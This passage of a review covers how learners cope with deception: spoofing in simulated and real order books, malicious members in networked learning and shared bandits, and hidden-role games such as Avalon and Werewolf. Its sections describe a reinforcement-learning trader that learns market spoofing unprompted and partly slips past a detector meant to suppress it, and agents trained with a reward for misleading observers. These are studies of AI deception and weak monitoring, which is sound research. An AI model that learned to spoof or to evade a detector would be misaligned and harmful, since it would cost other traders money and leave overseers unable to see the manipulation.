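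Only traders who use the book can be fooled by it. They could protect themselves completely by ignoring it, but most of its orders are genuine, and traders usually lose more by giving up that information than by being misled now and then. Spoofing remains profitable as long as enough traders keep learning from the book. Wang and colleagues let the manipulator decide whether to spoof in three of the environments, and it always chose to spoof.

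### Ignoring part of the book

Learners can discount only the evidence that a manipulator is likely to fake, like customers who discount other people's purchases but not their refusals. The spoofer's order always sits just behind the best bid, so Wang and colleagues tested learners who ignore the second-best price on each side. In a market without spoofing, this did not measurably reduce their earnings. With small shocks and noisy observations, for example, a learner earned 658 whether or not it ignored the second-best price, but 650 if it ignored the best price instead.

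In the same environment, a market of learners who remembered five trades earned about 42,100 in total without spoofing and 41,700 with it. When they all ignored the second price level, they earned 42,100 despite the spoofer. But in some equilibria in the detailed results, everyone reads the whole book and suffers from spoofing, even though they could have ignored a level. A single trader may therefore gain nothing by being the first to ignore it, perhaps because other traders' inflated bids are real and a buyer still has to compete with them.

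The spoofer can respond by placing its order further from the best bid. Against learners who read the whole book, moving the order back one level reduced the spoofer's extra profit from 42 to 11. The defence helps even if the spoofer adapts, because it pushes fake orders to where they have less effect.

Another option is to leave the learner's beliefs alone and adjust the price it offers. Bidding slightly more than those beliefs imply worked better than bidding slightly less. The lower bid is meant to guard against inflated beliefs, but it usually reduced profits considerably in markets without a spoofer. The higher bid corrects for the learner's formula, which covers only the current order and leaves out the value of trading quickly and returning to trade again. With large shocks and accurate observations, bidding higher raised total gains in a market without a spoofer from 41,200–41,800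 to about 42,200, but gains fell to 41,500–41,800 when a spoofer was present. The adjustment makes learners better traders but does little to protect them from spoofing. Traders who could combine it with ignoring the second price level earned roughly the same with and without a spoofer.

The exchange can also hide the best prices from everyone, which makes it harder to place a fake order safely near the top of the book. With small shocks and noisy observations, hiding one price level on each side stopped the manipulator from spoofing and recovered about a third of the traders' losses. With large shocks, hidden orders were often out of date by the time they became visible, and traders did worse than when the book was fully visible and spoofed.

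### Better spoofers and more liquid markets

The spoofer in these experiments follows a simple rule. *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines how much more it could earn by choosing its selling price well. The market contains 12 zero-intelligence traders, 12 learners and a *market maker*, which continually offers both to buy and to sell. The market maker's orders start 8 ticks from the estimated value and are 10 ticks apart in the most liquid version of the market, compared with 128 and 100 ticks in the least liquid.

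Gu and colleagues tested three spoofers that all place the same fake bid for 200 units. The baseline spoofer sells at one tick above the estimated value. A second uses the best fixed price from a systematic search, and a third adjusts its price to market conditions using reinforcement learning, which improves a strategy through trial and error. The baseline spoofer left learners better off in most of the markets because it sold to them so cheaply. The other two earned much more and generally made learners worse off, especially in illiquid markets.

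The best fixed price was 10 ticks above the estimated value in the most liquid market and 140 above it in the least liquid. Much of the difference comes from the belief formula, in which a fake bid adds failures to R(P), while the market maker's nearby sell offers add to A(P) and make lower bids look reasonable again. The market maker also competes with the spoofer to sell.

Gu and colleagues don't separate the profit due to the fake bid from what the same sell orders would have earned without it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, most of the manipulator's profit came from ordinary trading, so Gu and colleagues' totals probably overstate the profit from deception. Gu and colleagues also keep the mix of traders fixed, although some learners might stop using the order book if they faced a stronger spoofer.

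The spoofers also have to wait between visits to the market, so other traders sometimes accept the fake bid. Returning about every 50 time steps instead of every 167 raised the fixed-price spoofer's profit by 35% in the most liquid market and 13% in the least liquid.

### How spoofable real order books are

Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, examined 88 million orders posted over four days on Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. They trained a neural network to predict the next second's price movement from the recent flow of orders. For each new order, they supposed that its owner also wanted to trade $100 worth on the other side of the book. They flagged the order if it made that small trade cheaper on average, after accounting for the risk that the larger, posted order would be filled.

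The method flagged 7% of all orders and 31% of those worth at least 4,500 dollars as orders that could have been used to mislead other traders. It cannot establish that they were, because genuine large orders can also move the price. The data do not identify traders, so Fabre and Challet could not check whether the owner of a flagged order had anything to sell on the other side. They cite the larger price movements after flagged orders as support for their method, but they selected those orders partly because the network predicted such movements. The movements were also small, averaging 0.0015% in the expected direction after large flagged orders, compared with 0.0005% after other large orders.

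The position of the flagged orders is more useful to a trader who wants to ignore part of the book. None of the large flagged orders were at the best price, and on average they were almost twice as far from it as other large orders. Some examples consisted of many orders at different prices at once, a tactic known as *layering*, and ignoring a single price level would give little protection against it.

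Wang and colleagues report that Lee, Eom and Park (2013) used Korea Exchange records that identified individual accounts, which let them connect orders to the investors who placed them. They found investors trying to make the book look unbalanced by placing orders that had little chance of trading. These investors usually targeted volatile stocks of smaller, less transparent companies.

### What enforcement cases establish

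US law defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Intent matters because cancelling orders is normal. One study that Wang and colleagues cite found that traders cancel 95% of limit orders on NASDAQ and that half of all orders last less than a second. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) reports that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives markets, filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, including a record $920 million settlement with JPMorgan.

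The size of a settlement does not measure the losses of traders who learn from the order book. Under the legal definition, an order can be spoofing even if nobody reacts to it. The commission notes that many traders compare the total numbers of bids and offers when deciding what to do, so it has reason to think they react. But a case can establish that a firm placed deceptive orders without showing which other traders changed their bids or what they would otherwise have paid.

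In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao with fraud and manipulation in the period before the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when US stock markets briefly lost about a trillion dollars in value. He had allegedly placed about 200 million dollars' worth of orders that suggested prices would fall, and replaced or modified them 19,000 times before cancelling them. The commission held him responsible for significant imbalances in the order book, but later research questioned whether he caused the crash. Investigators cannot rerun the real market without his orders, as Wang and colleagues could with their simulated market.

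### An algorithm that learns to spoof

Intent is harder to establish when nobody has told an algorithm to spoof. Byrd studied this case with an agent that learns by trial and error which actions bring the most profit in each situation. It could buy immediately, place bids slightly below the current price, sell, cancel or refresh its bids, or do nothing. None of these actions is spoofing by itself. The simulated market also contained ten fast traders that used imbalances in the order book to predict prices.

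An agent that could only buy, sell or do nothing earned about 405 dollars a day. The agent with all the actions available learned to place large bids, sell after the price rose and cancel the bids. It earned about 62,000 dollars a day with bids of 2,500 shares and 121,000 with bids of 1,500. A spoofing strategy that Byrd wrote by hand earned 89,000. Most of the profit came from the traders that read the order book.

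Byrd chose the size of the agent's bids and had already checked that its actions could be combined into a profitable spoofing strategy, but the agent learned the sequence from profit alone. Under the commission's guidance, reckless trading does not count as spoofing, so Byrd suggests that this kind of inadvertent spoofing by an algorithm may not currently be a violation.

As a remedy, Byrd trained a detector on the handwritten spoofer's behaviour and used it either to reduce the learning agent's reward for suspicious trades or to make suspicious actions less likely. The detector's average score, where 1 means certain spoofing, fell from 0.76 to between 0.04 and 0.07, and the agent still earned 20,000 to 22,000 dollars a day. But the order-book traders continued to lose about 85,000 dollars, compared with less than 2,000 when the agent could not place waiting bids, so some manipulation may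 have continued undetected. Byrd acknowledges that this method can suppress only behaviour that the detector recognises.

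## Learners that share findings when some of the group are malicious

Customers in a line and traders on an exchange have to infer what others know from their actions. Members of a group can instead share their findings, but a malicious member can then mislead the others more directly. The damage depends largely on whether the others can check what they are told.

### Averaging beliefs in a network

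Suppose a network of sensors has to decide which of two hypotheses, θ₁ or θ₂, is true. Each sensor sees a new private signal every round but communicates only with its neighbours. To apply Bayes' rule to a neighbour's belief, it would need to know whose signals that belief already reflects, and therefore the layout of the whole network. Researchers study simpler rules for this reason. Under the *log-linear* rule, each agent updates on its own signal, sends the result to its neighbours, and averages the log odds it receives with its own. Agent k's new log odds on θ₁ are

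$$\lambda_k^{\text{new}} = \sum_{\ell} a_{\ell k}\left[\lambda_\ell + \log\frac{L_\ell(\zeta_\ell \mid \theta_1)}{L_\ell(\zeta_\ell \mid \theta_2)}\right]$$

Here λ is an agent's previous log odds, ζ is its latest signal, and L is the probability of that signal under each hypothesis. The weights a, which agent k gives to itself and its neighbours, add up to 1.

If two agents start at 50% and both see a signal for θ₁ that is right 80% of the time, each moves to 80%, and so does their average. Pooling the two signals would justify a belief of 94%. The rule is slow, but it adds evidence every round, so an honest network still converges on the truth. In the long run, the network's log odds for the truth grow at the average rate of its members' evidence, weighted by each member's *centrality* u, or lasting influence on the others. Agents with poor signals gain most from averaging. An agent whose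 signals are as good as everyone else's learns no faster in the long run than it would alone, although averaging reduces the effect of its unlucky signals.

*Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules* (2026) proves that honest groups can converge to the truth without this exact formula, even when agents use different averaging rules and change them over time. Honest mistakes can still spread. *Contagious Misinterpretations* (2026) gives conditions under which sharing interpretations of evidence prevents a group from learning the truth when it otherwise would have, or helps a group that would otherwise have failed.

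### Lying without knowing the truth

*Deception in Social Learning* (Ntemos, Bordignon and colleagues, 2021), which shares its title with Chelărescu's review, adds adversaries who follow the averaging rule but replace L with a false likelihood function L̂. These adversaries don't know which hypothesis is true, but they can still mislead the network by reversing their evidence. When a signal favours θ₁, they update as if it strongly favoured θ₂. Their signals point to the truth more often than not, so the reversed signals usually point away from it. Adversaries whose signals carry no information can't do this, and the paper proves that they can mislead the network under at most one of the two hypotheses.

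If θ* is the true hypothesis and θ the false one, every agent's belief converges on the false one when

$$\sum_{\text{honest}} u_k\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{L_k(\zeta_k \mid \theta^*)}{L_k(\zeta_k \mid \theta)}\right] < \sum_{\text{malicious}} u_k\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\hat L_k(\zeta_k \mid \theta)}{\hat L_k(\zeta_k \mid \theta^*)}\right]$$

Everyone converges on the truth if the honest agents' average evidence for it in each round, weighted by their influence, is larger than the adversaries' false evidence against it.

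Suppose every signal is right with probability p, and the adversaries treat each one as if it favoured the opposite hypothesis by odds of r to 1. If M is the adversaries' share of total influence, the condition becomes

$$\frac{M}{1-M} > \frac{\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)}{\log r}$$

| Accuracy of signals | Odds the adversaries use | Influence they need |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 to 1, as honest agents do | 50% |
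| 80% | 199 to 1 | 21% |
| 90% | 9 to 1, as honest agents do | 50% |
| 90% | 199 to 1 | 29% |
| 90% | 99,999 to 1 | 16% |

Ntemos and colleagues simulated 15 agents, four of them malicious, with odds of 199 to 1. In a randomly generated network, the adversaries misled everyone when signals were 80% accurate but failed at 90%. This fits the table if the adversaries' influence was close to their 27% share of the group. In a star-shaped network with an adversary at the centre, they had about 49% of the influence and succeeded at both levels of accuracy. With odds of 99,999 to 1, they also succeeded in the random network at 90% accuracy. Each honest agent would have found the truth alone, because its own signals were informative.

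An adversary can always construct false likelihoods that work whichever hypothesis is true, provided it knows the left side of the condition under each one. In theory, a single adversary with informative signals is enough. But in a network of 100 equally influential agents with 80% accurate signals, a lone adversary that simply reversed its evidence would have to treat each signal as odds of more than 10⁵⁹ to 1. Honest agents could easily notice such extreme swings, but the agents in this model don't look for them.

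Adversaries who reverse the evidence without knowing the network can fail if the same signal is the more common one under both hypotheses. In another simulation, one signal appeared 80% of the time under θ₁ and 55% under θ₂. Adversaries who treated it as strong evidence for θ₂ misled the network when θ₁ was true but pushed it towards the correct answer when θ₂ was true. Adversaries who knew the honest agents' total evidence succeeded in both cases, while those who chose false likelihoods at random failed in both.

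### Dropping extreme beliefs

The attack depends on extreme reports, so an obvious defence is to ignore them. *A New Approach for Distributed Hypothesis Testing with Extensions to Byzantine-Resilience* (2019) describes this method, called *trimming*. (Engineers use "Byzantine" for members that may behave in any way.) An agent that may have up to f malicious neighbours needs at least 2f + 1 neighbours in total. For each hypothesis, it discards the f highest and f lowest beliefs its neighbours report and uses the rest.

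A malicious neighbour's report can survive trimming only if it falls between honest ones, because at least one of the f reports discarded above it and at least one of the f discarded below it must be honest. The agent can trim reports without knowing who is lying or which hypothesis is true.

Trimming discards 2f reports even when everyone is honest, so with ten neighbours and f = 2 it discards four of the ten. If the reports are equally reliable, the loss of precision is smaller than the share of reports discarded. For large groups with normally distributed errors, even the median, which keeps only the middle report, is as precise as a mean taken over 64% as many reports.

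Trimming requires far more of the network when only a few members have useful evidence. If one neighbour can tell the hypotheses apart and the others can't, its belief will be the most extreme and the agent will discard it. *A New Approach to Distributed Hypothesis Testing and Non-Bayesian Learning* (2019) therefore requires at least 2f + 1 members who can distinguish each pair of hypotheses, unless everyone can, and enough connections for their findings to spread despite the trimming. Guarding against even one malicious neighbour takes three such members. Ntemos and colleagues object that these requirements are strict. In their star-shaped network, for example, the outer agents have only one neighbour and can't trim at all.

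### Recommendations in a shared bandit

A *multi-armed bandit*, named after slot machines, is a repeated choice among K options, or arms, whose average rewards are unknown. A diner choosing among a city's restaurants faces this kind of problem. Regret is the expected loss in total reward compared with always choosing the best arm. If an inferior arm's average reward is Δ below the best arm's, a learner needs on the order of log T/Δ² tries over T rounds to rule it out. Each try adds Δ to the regret, so the arm adds about log T/Δ in total. A learner working alone incurs this regret for each of the K − 1 inferior arms.

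*Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2020) starts from a scheme in which n honest members divide the work of exploring K arms. Each member permanently explores about K/n arms, plus two extra arms that can change. From time to time, it asks a random member which arm that member has played most, and replaces the worse of its two extra arms with the answer. The best arm gradually spreads through the group, and each member's long-run regret falls to the order of (K/n) log T/Δ.

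A single malicious member can cancel this gain by recommending arms at random, because the others then have to keep testing every bad arm. Their regret returns to the order of K log T/Δ, no matter how many honest members there are.

Vial and colleagues therefore have members block those who give bad advice. A member tries the recommended arm for one phase, and if that arm doesn't become the one it plays most, it temporarily stops asking the recommender for advice. In their experiments, phase j ends at round j², and a member who gives bad advice in phase j is blocked until phase j². A malicious member caught in phase 10, at round 100, can't give advice again until round 10,000. If it gives bad advice then, the next block lasts until about round 100 million. Persistent offenders therefore have few chances to do harm, while honest members who make mistakes early return fairly soon.

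With these settings and m malicious members, and if all inferior arms have the same gap, the bound on an honest member's regret is

$$R_T \le \frac{16\log T}{\Delta}\,\min\{3m + S + 7,\; K-1\} + C$$

S is the number of arms that each member always explores, and C doesn't depend on T. The expression in braces is roughly the number of inferior arms that add to the member's regret. With 100 arms, 25 honest members and S = 4, it is 99 for a learner on its own, 11 for a group with no malicious members, 14 with one and 41 with ten. Each malicious member thus adds about as much to an honest member's regret as three more inferior arms would.

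Vial and colleagues say that cooperation helps when m is below K(1 − 1/n), which is 96 here, but this threshold leaves out the constants. With them included, the bound for cooperation is lower than the bound for learning alone only up to 29 malicious members. Since there are 25 honest members, blocking can work even when most of the group is malicious.

The constant C is a more serious limitation. With a gap of 0.1, its largest term is about 400⁸, or more than 10²⁰. Regret can't exceed the number of rounds, so the bound is uninformative for any run of realistic length. The evidence for shorter runs comes from simulations. With 25 honest members, ten malicious ones and 100 arms, blocking cut regret to less than half its level under the original scheme. Regret was also closer to that of members who knew from the start whom to block than to that of members who never communicated.

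### When honest members block one another

These results assume that everyone can ask everyone else. *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2022) shows that the same rule can fail badly when members can ask only a few neighbours.

They use a line of honest members who all have the same malicious neighbour. The best arm is known at the left end and has to travel to the right. Suppose Ann stands to the left of Bob, and both know only bad arms. The malicious neighbour recommends a mediocre arm to Bob. Ann then honestly recommends the best arm she knows, which is worse than the mediocre one, so Bob blocks her. The best arm can reach Bob only through Ann, and by the time he unblocks her, the malicious neighbour can do the same to another pair further along the line.

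The blocks grow so quickly that the delay is doubly exponential in the length of the line. In the proof, the first block begins shortly after phase 256 and lasts until phase 66,564, and the next lasts until about phase 4.4 billion. The last person in a line of six may have to wait until then to hear of the best arm. The malicious neighbour causes this delay partly by giving Bob better advice than he already has.

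Under the repaired rule, a member still blocks a neighbour whose recommended arm does poorly, but only if the member hasn't recently changed its view of which arm is best. Bob has just switched to the mediocre arm, so he would not yet block Ann. With this rule, only malicious members who are direct neighbours add to a learner's long-run regret. The constant also shrinks, from more than 10²⁰ to roughly a million in the example above, if we ignore logarithms and fixed factors.

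Vial and colleagues tested both rules in random networks of 25 honest and ten malicious members. When each pair had a one in four chance of being connected, and malicious members recommended the bad arms that a learner had tried least, the old rule did worse than ignoring the network. The new rule did better than both ignoring the network and trusting everyone at every connection density they tried. They ran it with less cautious settings than those in the proof, which they found too conservative in practice. In fully connected networks, the old rule did slightly better than the new one because it blocked malicious members more aggressively.

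### Trimming reports of rewards

Members of a group can also share the average reward they got from each arm, then trim the reports by dropping the highest and lowest. Suppose an arm pays 0.90 on average. Eight honest neighbours report values between 0.86 and 0.94, and two malicious ones report 0.10. The plain average is 0.74. Dropping the two highest and two lowest reports removes both false ones and gives about 0.89. This is still slightly too low because the two highest reports were honest. Zhu, Koppel and colleagues (2023) also note in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits* that trimming doesn't remove all bias.

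*Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (Hu, Wang and Chen, 2025) presents an algorithm that tolerates malicious neighbours if their share, α, is known and below one half. Its regret bound grows with 1/(1 − 2α), where 1 − 2α is the share of reports left after trimming. This factor is 1.7 when α is 20%, 5 when it is 40% and 10 when it is 45%. Zhu and colleagues had already proved that no algorithm can avoid this factor in the long run.

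With ten reports, a tolerance of 40% leaves two, while 45% leaves the equivalent of one, which is no better than learning alone. Hu and colleagues' guarantee also has an extra factor of log T, about 11 at 50,000 rounds, so small groups may gain nothing.

In Hu and colleagues' own test, each honest member had at most one malicious neighbour, and the malicious members gave false reports, such as 0.1 for an arm with a reward of 0.9. The new algorithm did better than an earlier trimming method, but only about as well as a learner that ignored its neighbours. They expect cooperation to help in larger networks, which they did not test.

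Trimming also works where members never learn whether a report was true. *Adaptive Learning for IRS-Assisted Wireless Networks* (2025) applies it to a wireless network where some users send false reports. Each honest user discards at most two honest reports for each malicious user, and the false reports that remain have a limited effect because every report lies between 0 and 1.

### What blocking needs that trimming doesn't

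Blocking requires a way to test advice. In the bandit, each member receives its own rewards, which malicious members can't alter, so it can try a recommended arm and judge the result. This lets blocking work even when most members are malicious. But a member has to try bad advice before it can block anyone, which takes time, and a malicious member can behave honestly until late in the run. Vial and colleagues suspect that this forces regret to rise in proportion to the number of malicious members. Trimming works immediately, without a test, but fails if half the reports are malicious. It also doesn't learn from experience, so an honest neighbour with unusual findings loses its influence every time, and a liar can keep reporting indefinitely.

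Even repeated interaction may not provide a usable test. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) describes two environments in which whatever protects the learner in one leaves it exposed in the other. Over K rounds, the learner's expected "security regret", a measure of lost protection, adds up to exactly K across the two environments, so it is at least K/2 in one of them. Therefore, no algorithm can guarantee that average security regret per round shrinks to zero against every possible response by hidden attackers.

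## Games in which some teammates are secretly opponents

Hidden-role games secretly split the players into two teams. The smaller team knows who everyone is, while most members of the larger team know only which team they are on and have to infer the other players' teams from their actions. Several players contribute to a result together, so a bad one casts suspicion on all of them, whereas a member of a shared bandit can try a recommended arm alone and judge the adviser by the result.

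In *Werewolf*, also called Mafia, the werewolves choose a victim each night, and by day all surviving players vote on whom to expel. *The Resistance: Avalon* adds joint missions. In its five-player version, three players are loyal and two are spies. In each of up to five rounds, a leader proposes a team of two or three and everyone votes on it. The members of an approved team then secretly play a success or a fail card. Loyal players must play success, but spies may play either, and one fail card makes the mission fail. The loyal team needs three successes and the spies need three failures. One loyal player, Merlin, knows who the spies are. If three missions succeed, a spy called the Assassin can still win for the spies by guessing who Merlin is.

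### What a mission reveals

Suppose the learner is an ordinary loyal player, and two of the other four players (Ada, Ben, Cy and Dee) are spies. There are six possible pairs of spies, and each of the four is in three of them, so each has a 50% chance of being a spy. Ada and Ben go on a mission and it fails.

If spies always sabotage, the failure rules out only the pair Cy and Dee. Ada and Ben each belong to three of the five remaining pairs, so the probability that each is a spy rises to 60%.

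Now suppose each spy sabotages half the time, independently of the other. The mission fails with probability 3/4 if Ada and Ben are both spies and 1/2 if only one of them is. Ada's probability becomes

$$\frac{\frac{3}{4}+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}}{\frac{3}{4}+4\times\frac{1}{2}} \approx 64\%$$

This is slightly higher than before because a failure is now stronger evidence that the team has two spies. The table gives Ada's probability under other assumptions and for a mission that succeeds.

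| Assumed chance that a spy sabotages | After a failure | After a success |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 0% |
| 50% | 64% | 38% |
| 10% | 66% | 48% |
| 0% | Cannot happen | 50% |

A failure is almost equally strong evidence whatever the learner assumes about spies, because loyal players can't cause one. Refusals in the line of buyers kept their value as evidence for a similar reason. A success may clear Ada completely or be no evidence at all, depending on how often spies choose not to cause a failure.

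Avalon also reveals the number of fail cards. If spies always sabotage, a single fail card means that exactly one of the two players is a spy, which puts the probability that Ada is a spy back at 50%. If spies sabotage half the time, a single fail card puts that probability at 60%. Two fail cards show that both players are spies. If the learner had gone on the mission with Ada, one fail card would have proved that she was a spy.

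### A patient spy

A spy can earn trust by letting an early mission succeed. Suppose Ada is a spy, and she and Ben succeed on the first mission. A learner who expects spies to sabotage every mission concludes that both are certainly loyal. A learner who expects sabotage half the time lowers the probability that Ada is a spy to 38%.

The learner then joins Ada and Ben on a three-person mission, and it fails. The learner who expected sabotage half the time now puts the probability that Ada is a spy at 58%. Without the earlier success it would be 64%, so holding back on that mission still lowers suspicion of her by six percentage points. The learner who expected constant sabotage does worse, because it has already given zero probability to every pair of spies that could explain the failure, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero. A learner who knew that spies always pass the first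 mission would have ignored the success and avoided both errors.

Each mission the spies let succeed brings the loyal team closer to winning. The spies can let two missions succeed at most before they have to sabotage all the rest or rely on the Assassin's guess.

### DeepRole

Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, developed DeepRole, a program that plays five-player Avalon without sending or reading messages. It keeps a joint belief over all 60 ways of dealing the roles instead of a separate suspicion for each player. This matters because there are exactly two spies, so evidence against Ada and Ben also helps to clear Cy and Dee. The program updates its belief as follows:

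$$b(\rho \mid h) \propto b(\rho)\; C(\rho,h) \prod_{i=1}^{5} \pi_i(h \mid \rho)$$

Here ρ is an assignment of roles, h is the public history of the game, and b(ρ) is the assignment's starting probability, 1/60. The term π is the probability that player i would have acted as they did if they held the role ρ gives them. C is 1 if the assignment is logically possible given the history and 0 otherwise.

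The program needs C because it calculates π for each player separately. For example, an assignment might treat Ada and Ben as both loyal even though their mission failed. Each of them would certainly have played a success card if loyal, so the contradiction doesn't show up in the product of their probabilities, and the program has to use C to remove the assignment.

DeepRole gets the values of π from strategies that it computes for every role. It computes these with *counterfactual regret minimisation*, which simulates the game repeatedly and makes an action more likely when it would have done better than the current strategy. Avalon has at least 10⁵⁶ situations that a player could tell apart, too many to play out in full, so DeepRole searches only part of the way ahead and uses 45 neural networks to estimate each side's chances from there. It did not train on human games.

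Serrino and colleagues first compared DeepRole with five other programs, including one that plays at random and one that relies on logical deduction. They filled four of the five seats with various mixtures of the programs and ran over 20,000 games for each mixture. In the fifth seat, DeepRole usually won more often than any other program, and always did when at least two of the other four players were also DeepRole. The weakest variant of DeepRole they tested was the one without the logical check.

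They then collected 2,189 games on ProAvalon.com in which people played with and against DeepRole, knowing which players were programs. The table shows how often the fifth player's team won.

| | DeepRole joins four DeepRoles | Human joins four DeepRoles | DeepRole joins four humans | Human joins four humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All games | 46.9% | 38.8% | 60.0% | 48.1% |
| As a loyal player | 34.4% | 25.6% | 51.4% | 40.3% |
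| As a spy | 65.6% | 57.8% | 67.4% | 59.7% |

The eight-point lead among four DeepRoles is based on thousands of games. The lead among four humans is less certain, because DeepRole played only 80 such games and was a spy in 43 of them (54%), more than the 40% expected from the deal. Spies win more often, so this inflates its overall win rate. Correcting for it lowers the win rate from 60% to about 58%, with a standard error of almost six points, so the remaining lead could be due to chance.

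DeepRole, as a loyal player among humans, quickly identified the spies in games where three missions succeeded. When three missions failed, it had often drawn the wrong conclusion about who they were. Loyal players can mislead it too. In one game that Serrino and colleagues describe, Merlin voted against teams that contained no spies to appear ignorant. In another, a human Merlin kept proposing spy-free teams, and DeepRole, playing the Assassin, correctly identified that player as Merlin.

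### Rewarding a spy for looking innocent

DeepRole deceives only when its search finds that deception helps it win. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) instead rewards agents directly for misleading others. In its game, *Rescue the General*, four blue soldiers know where a general is and have to drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier has to find the general and shoot him, and one green lumberjack harvests trees. The soldiers see only a few tiles around them and can communicate only by moving and shooting. Blue and green players can't see which team anyone else is on.

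For each action a, the red agent receives a bonus of −log ρ, where

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{red}}(a)}{\sum_z P(z)\,\pi_z(a)}$$

P(z) is red's estimate of the probability an observer assigns to red being on team z. π is the probability that a member of that team would take the action in the situation the observer believes red is in. By Bayes' rule, ρ is the factor by which the action multiplies the observer's belief that the player is red.

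Suppose a blue observer gives a stranger a 20% chance of being red, 20% of being green and 60% of being blue. If the stranger takes an action that red players take half the time and others take a tenth of the time, ρ is about 2.8, the observer's suspicion that the stranger is red rises to 56%, and red's bonus is about −1.0. If green players are instead the ones who take the action half the time, and others take it a tenth of the time, ρ is 0.56, suspicion falls to 11%, and red's bonus is about 0.6. If the observer is already certain, the action doesn't change their belief, so ρ is 1 and the bonus is zero. The observer's viewpoint also matters, because shooting towards the general gives red away only if the observer thinks red knows the general is there.

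Aitchison and colleagues trained four sets of agents with the bonus and four without. Blue players gave the correct team an average probability of 0.617 when red had received the bonus and 0.707 when it had not. The researchers report that guessing from team sizes alone would give 0.659, and conclude that deceived players did worse than if they had observed nothing. But the 95% margins of error are 0.08 and 0.07, so the two ranges overlap and neither result is clearly different from 0.659.

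With the bonus, red's average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21. Red scores 10 for killing the general, 5 if time runs out and −10 if blue rescues him, so these averages imply that red avoided defeat in roughly 6–9% of games without the bonus and 14–19% with it. Aitchison and colleagues call the effect minor, and it appeared only at the end of training. The green players, who received no bonus, also learned to hide their team. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that green did this to protect itself from blue, because red had begun to imitate green.

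### When spies depart from the expected strategy

DeepRole and the red agent both treat their models of how each role behaves as correct. DeepRole uses its own computed strategies as the model, while the red agent learns to predict the other agents' strategies during training, using their actual strategies as training targets. If a spy passes missions more often than DeepRole's strategy would, DeepRole underestimates the chance that this player is a spy, as in the table of successes above. If blue comes to expect red to behave like green, the red agent may receive a bonus for actions that no longer fool anyone. The red agent models only what observers think of it, so an observer that reasons one level deeper could exploit this.

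The logical check in DeepRole doesn't have this weakness, because it depends only on the rules. A learner can also choose a strategy that doesn't require it to predict the spies. In *Hidden-Role Games*, Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023) calculate the win rate the loyal team can guarantee even if the spies know its strategy and respond as well as possible. In five-player Avalon without special roles, this rate is 30%. Adding Merlin raises it to 67%, which is what the team would achieve if it always completed its missions and the Assassin had to guess among three loyal players. If one of the two spies is hidden from Merlin, the rate falls to 41%.

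These guarantees require private messages and cryptographic procedures that let the players imitate a trusted coordinator. People around a table can't realistically carry out these procedures, and DeepRole can't communicate at all, which may explain much of the gap between 67% and the 34% that loyal DeepRoles achieve among themselves. The spies' knowledge of the loyal team's strategy also matters, because otherwise loyal players could agree on a password and identify one another immediately.

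A third approach is to learn from records how spies usually behave. Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, trained a neural network on over 100,000 human games of Avalon to estimate each player's role from teams, votes and mission results. Their agent, GRAIL, combines these estimates with the rule that there are exactly two spies. A language model raises or lowers the suspicion of each player based on the discussion, and writes the agent's messages. This approach avoids computing the spies' strategy, but its estimates are reliable only if new opponents behave like the players in the recorded games.

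### How language models play

Language models can fail even at the logical part of these games. Rahimirad and colleagues gave several models a puzzle with five players, two of whom are spies. A mission with Alice and Bob fails, and so does one with Carol and Dave. Each pair must contain one spy, so Eve is loyal. Two smaller versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did not reach this conclusion, but larger models did.

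Rahimirad and colleagues then tested whole teams in a six-player game without special roles, with four loyal players against two spies. Averaged over three kinds of language-model spies, with 20 games against each, loyal teams won as follows:

| Loyal team | Games won |
|---|---|
| GRAIL | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1, full size | 65% |
| ReCon, an earlier method of prompting a model to resist deception | 30% |
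| o4-mini | 27% |

Sixty games were too few to show that GRAIL plays better than the full DeepSeek-R1, but GRAIL produces less than a tenth as much text. It still won 75% of games when it judged roles without its language model and used a small model to write its messages. When Rahimirad and colleagues tested ordinary language models without GRAIL, a larger one did worse than a smaller one because it gave in when spies asked to join a mission. This is a form of the conformity that also affects models when they read one another's answers.

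They also had three copies of an agent play alongside one human against two human spies. The loyal team won 10 of 15 games (67%) with GRAIL and 4 of 15 (27%) with o4-mini, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). GRAIL was less certain of people's roles than of language models' roles, which Rahimirad and colleagues attribute to people being better at deception. Still, these spies were novices and played far from perfectly. According to Carminati and colleagues, no strategy can guarantee the loyal team a win rate above 33% in the six-player game without special roles, so ideal spies who knew GRAIL's strategy would hold it to half its actual win rate or less.

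*CaM-Wolf* (2026) reports that in Werewolf, the werewolves, who must deceive the villagers, won notably more often than the villagers whichever language model played. It attributes much of this gap to the models' difficulty in weighing incomplete evidence. Because win rates also depend on which roles a model receives, *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) estimates each model's skill separately for every role, using about 31,500 games of eight-player Werewolf. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) instead separates tasks that require a model to infer roles from tasks that require it to change how others vote.

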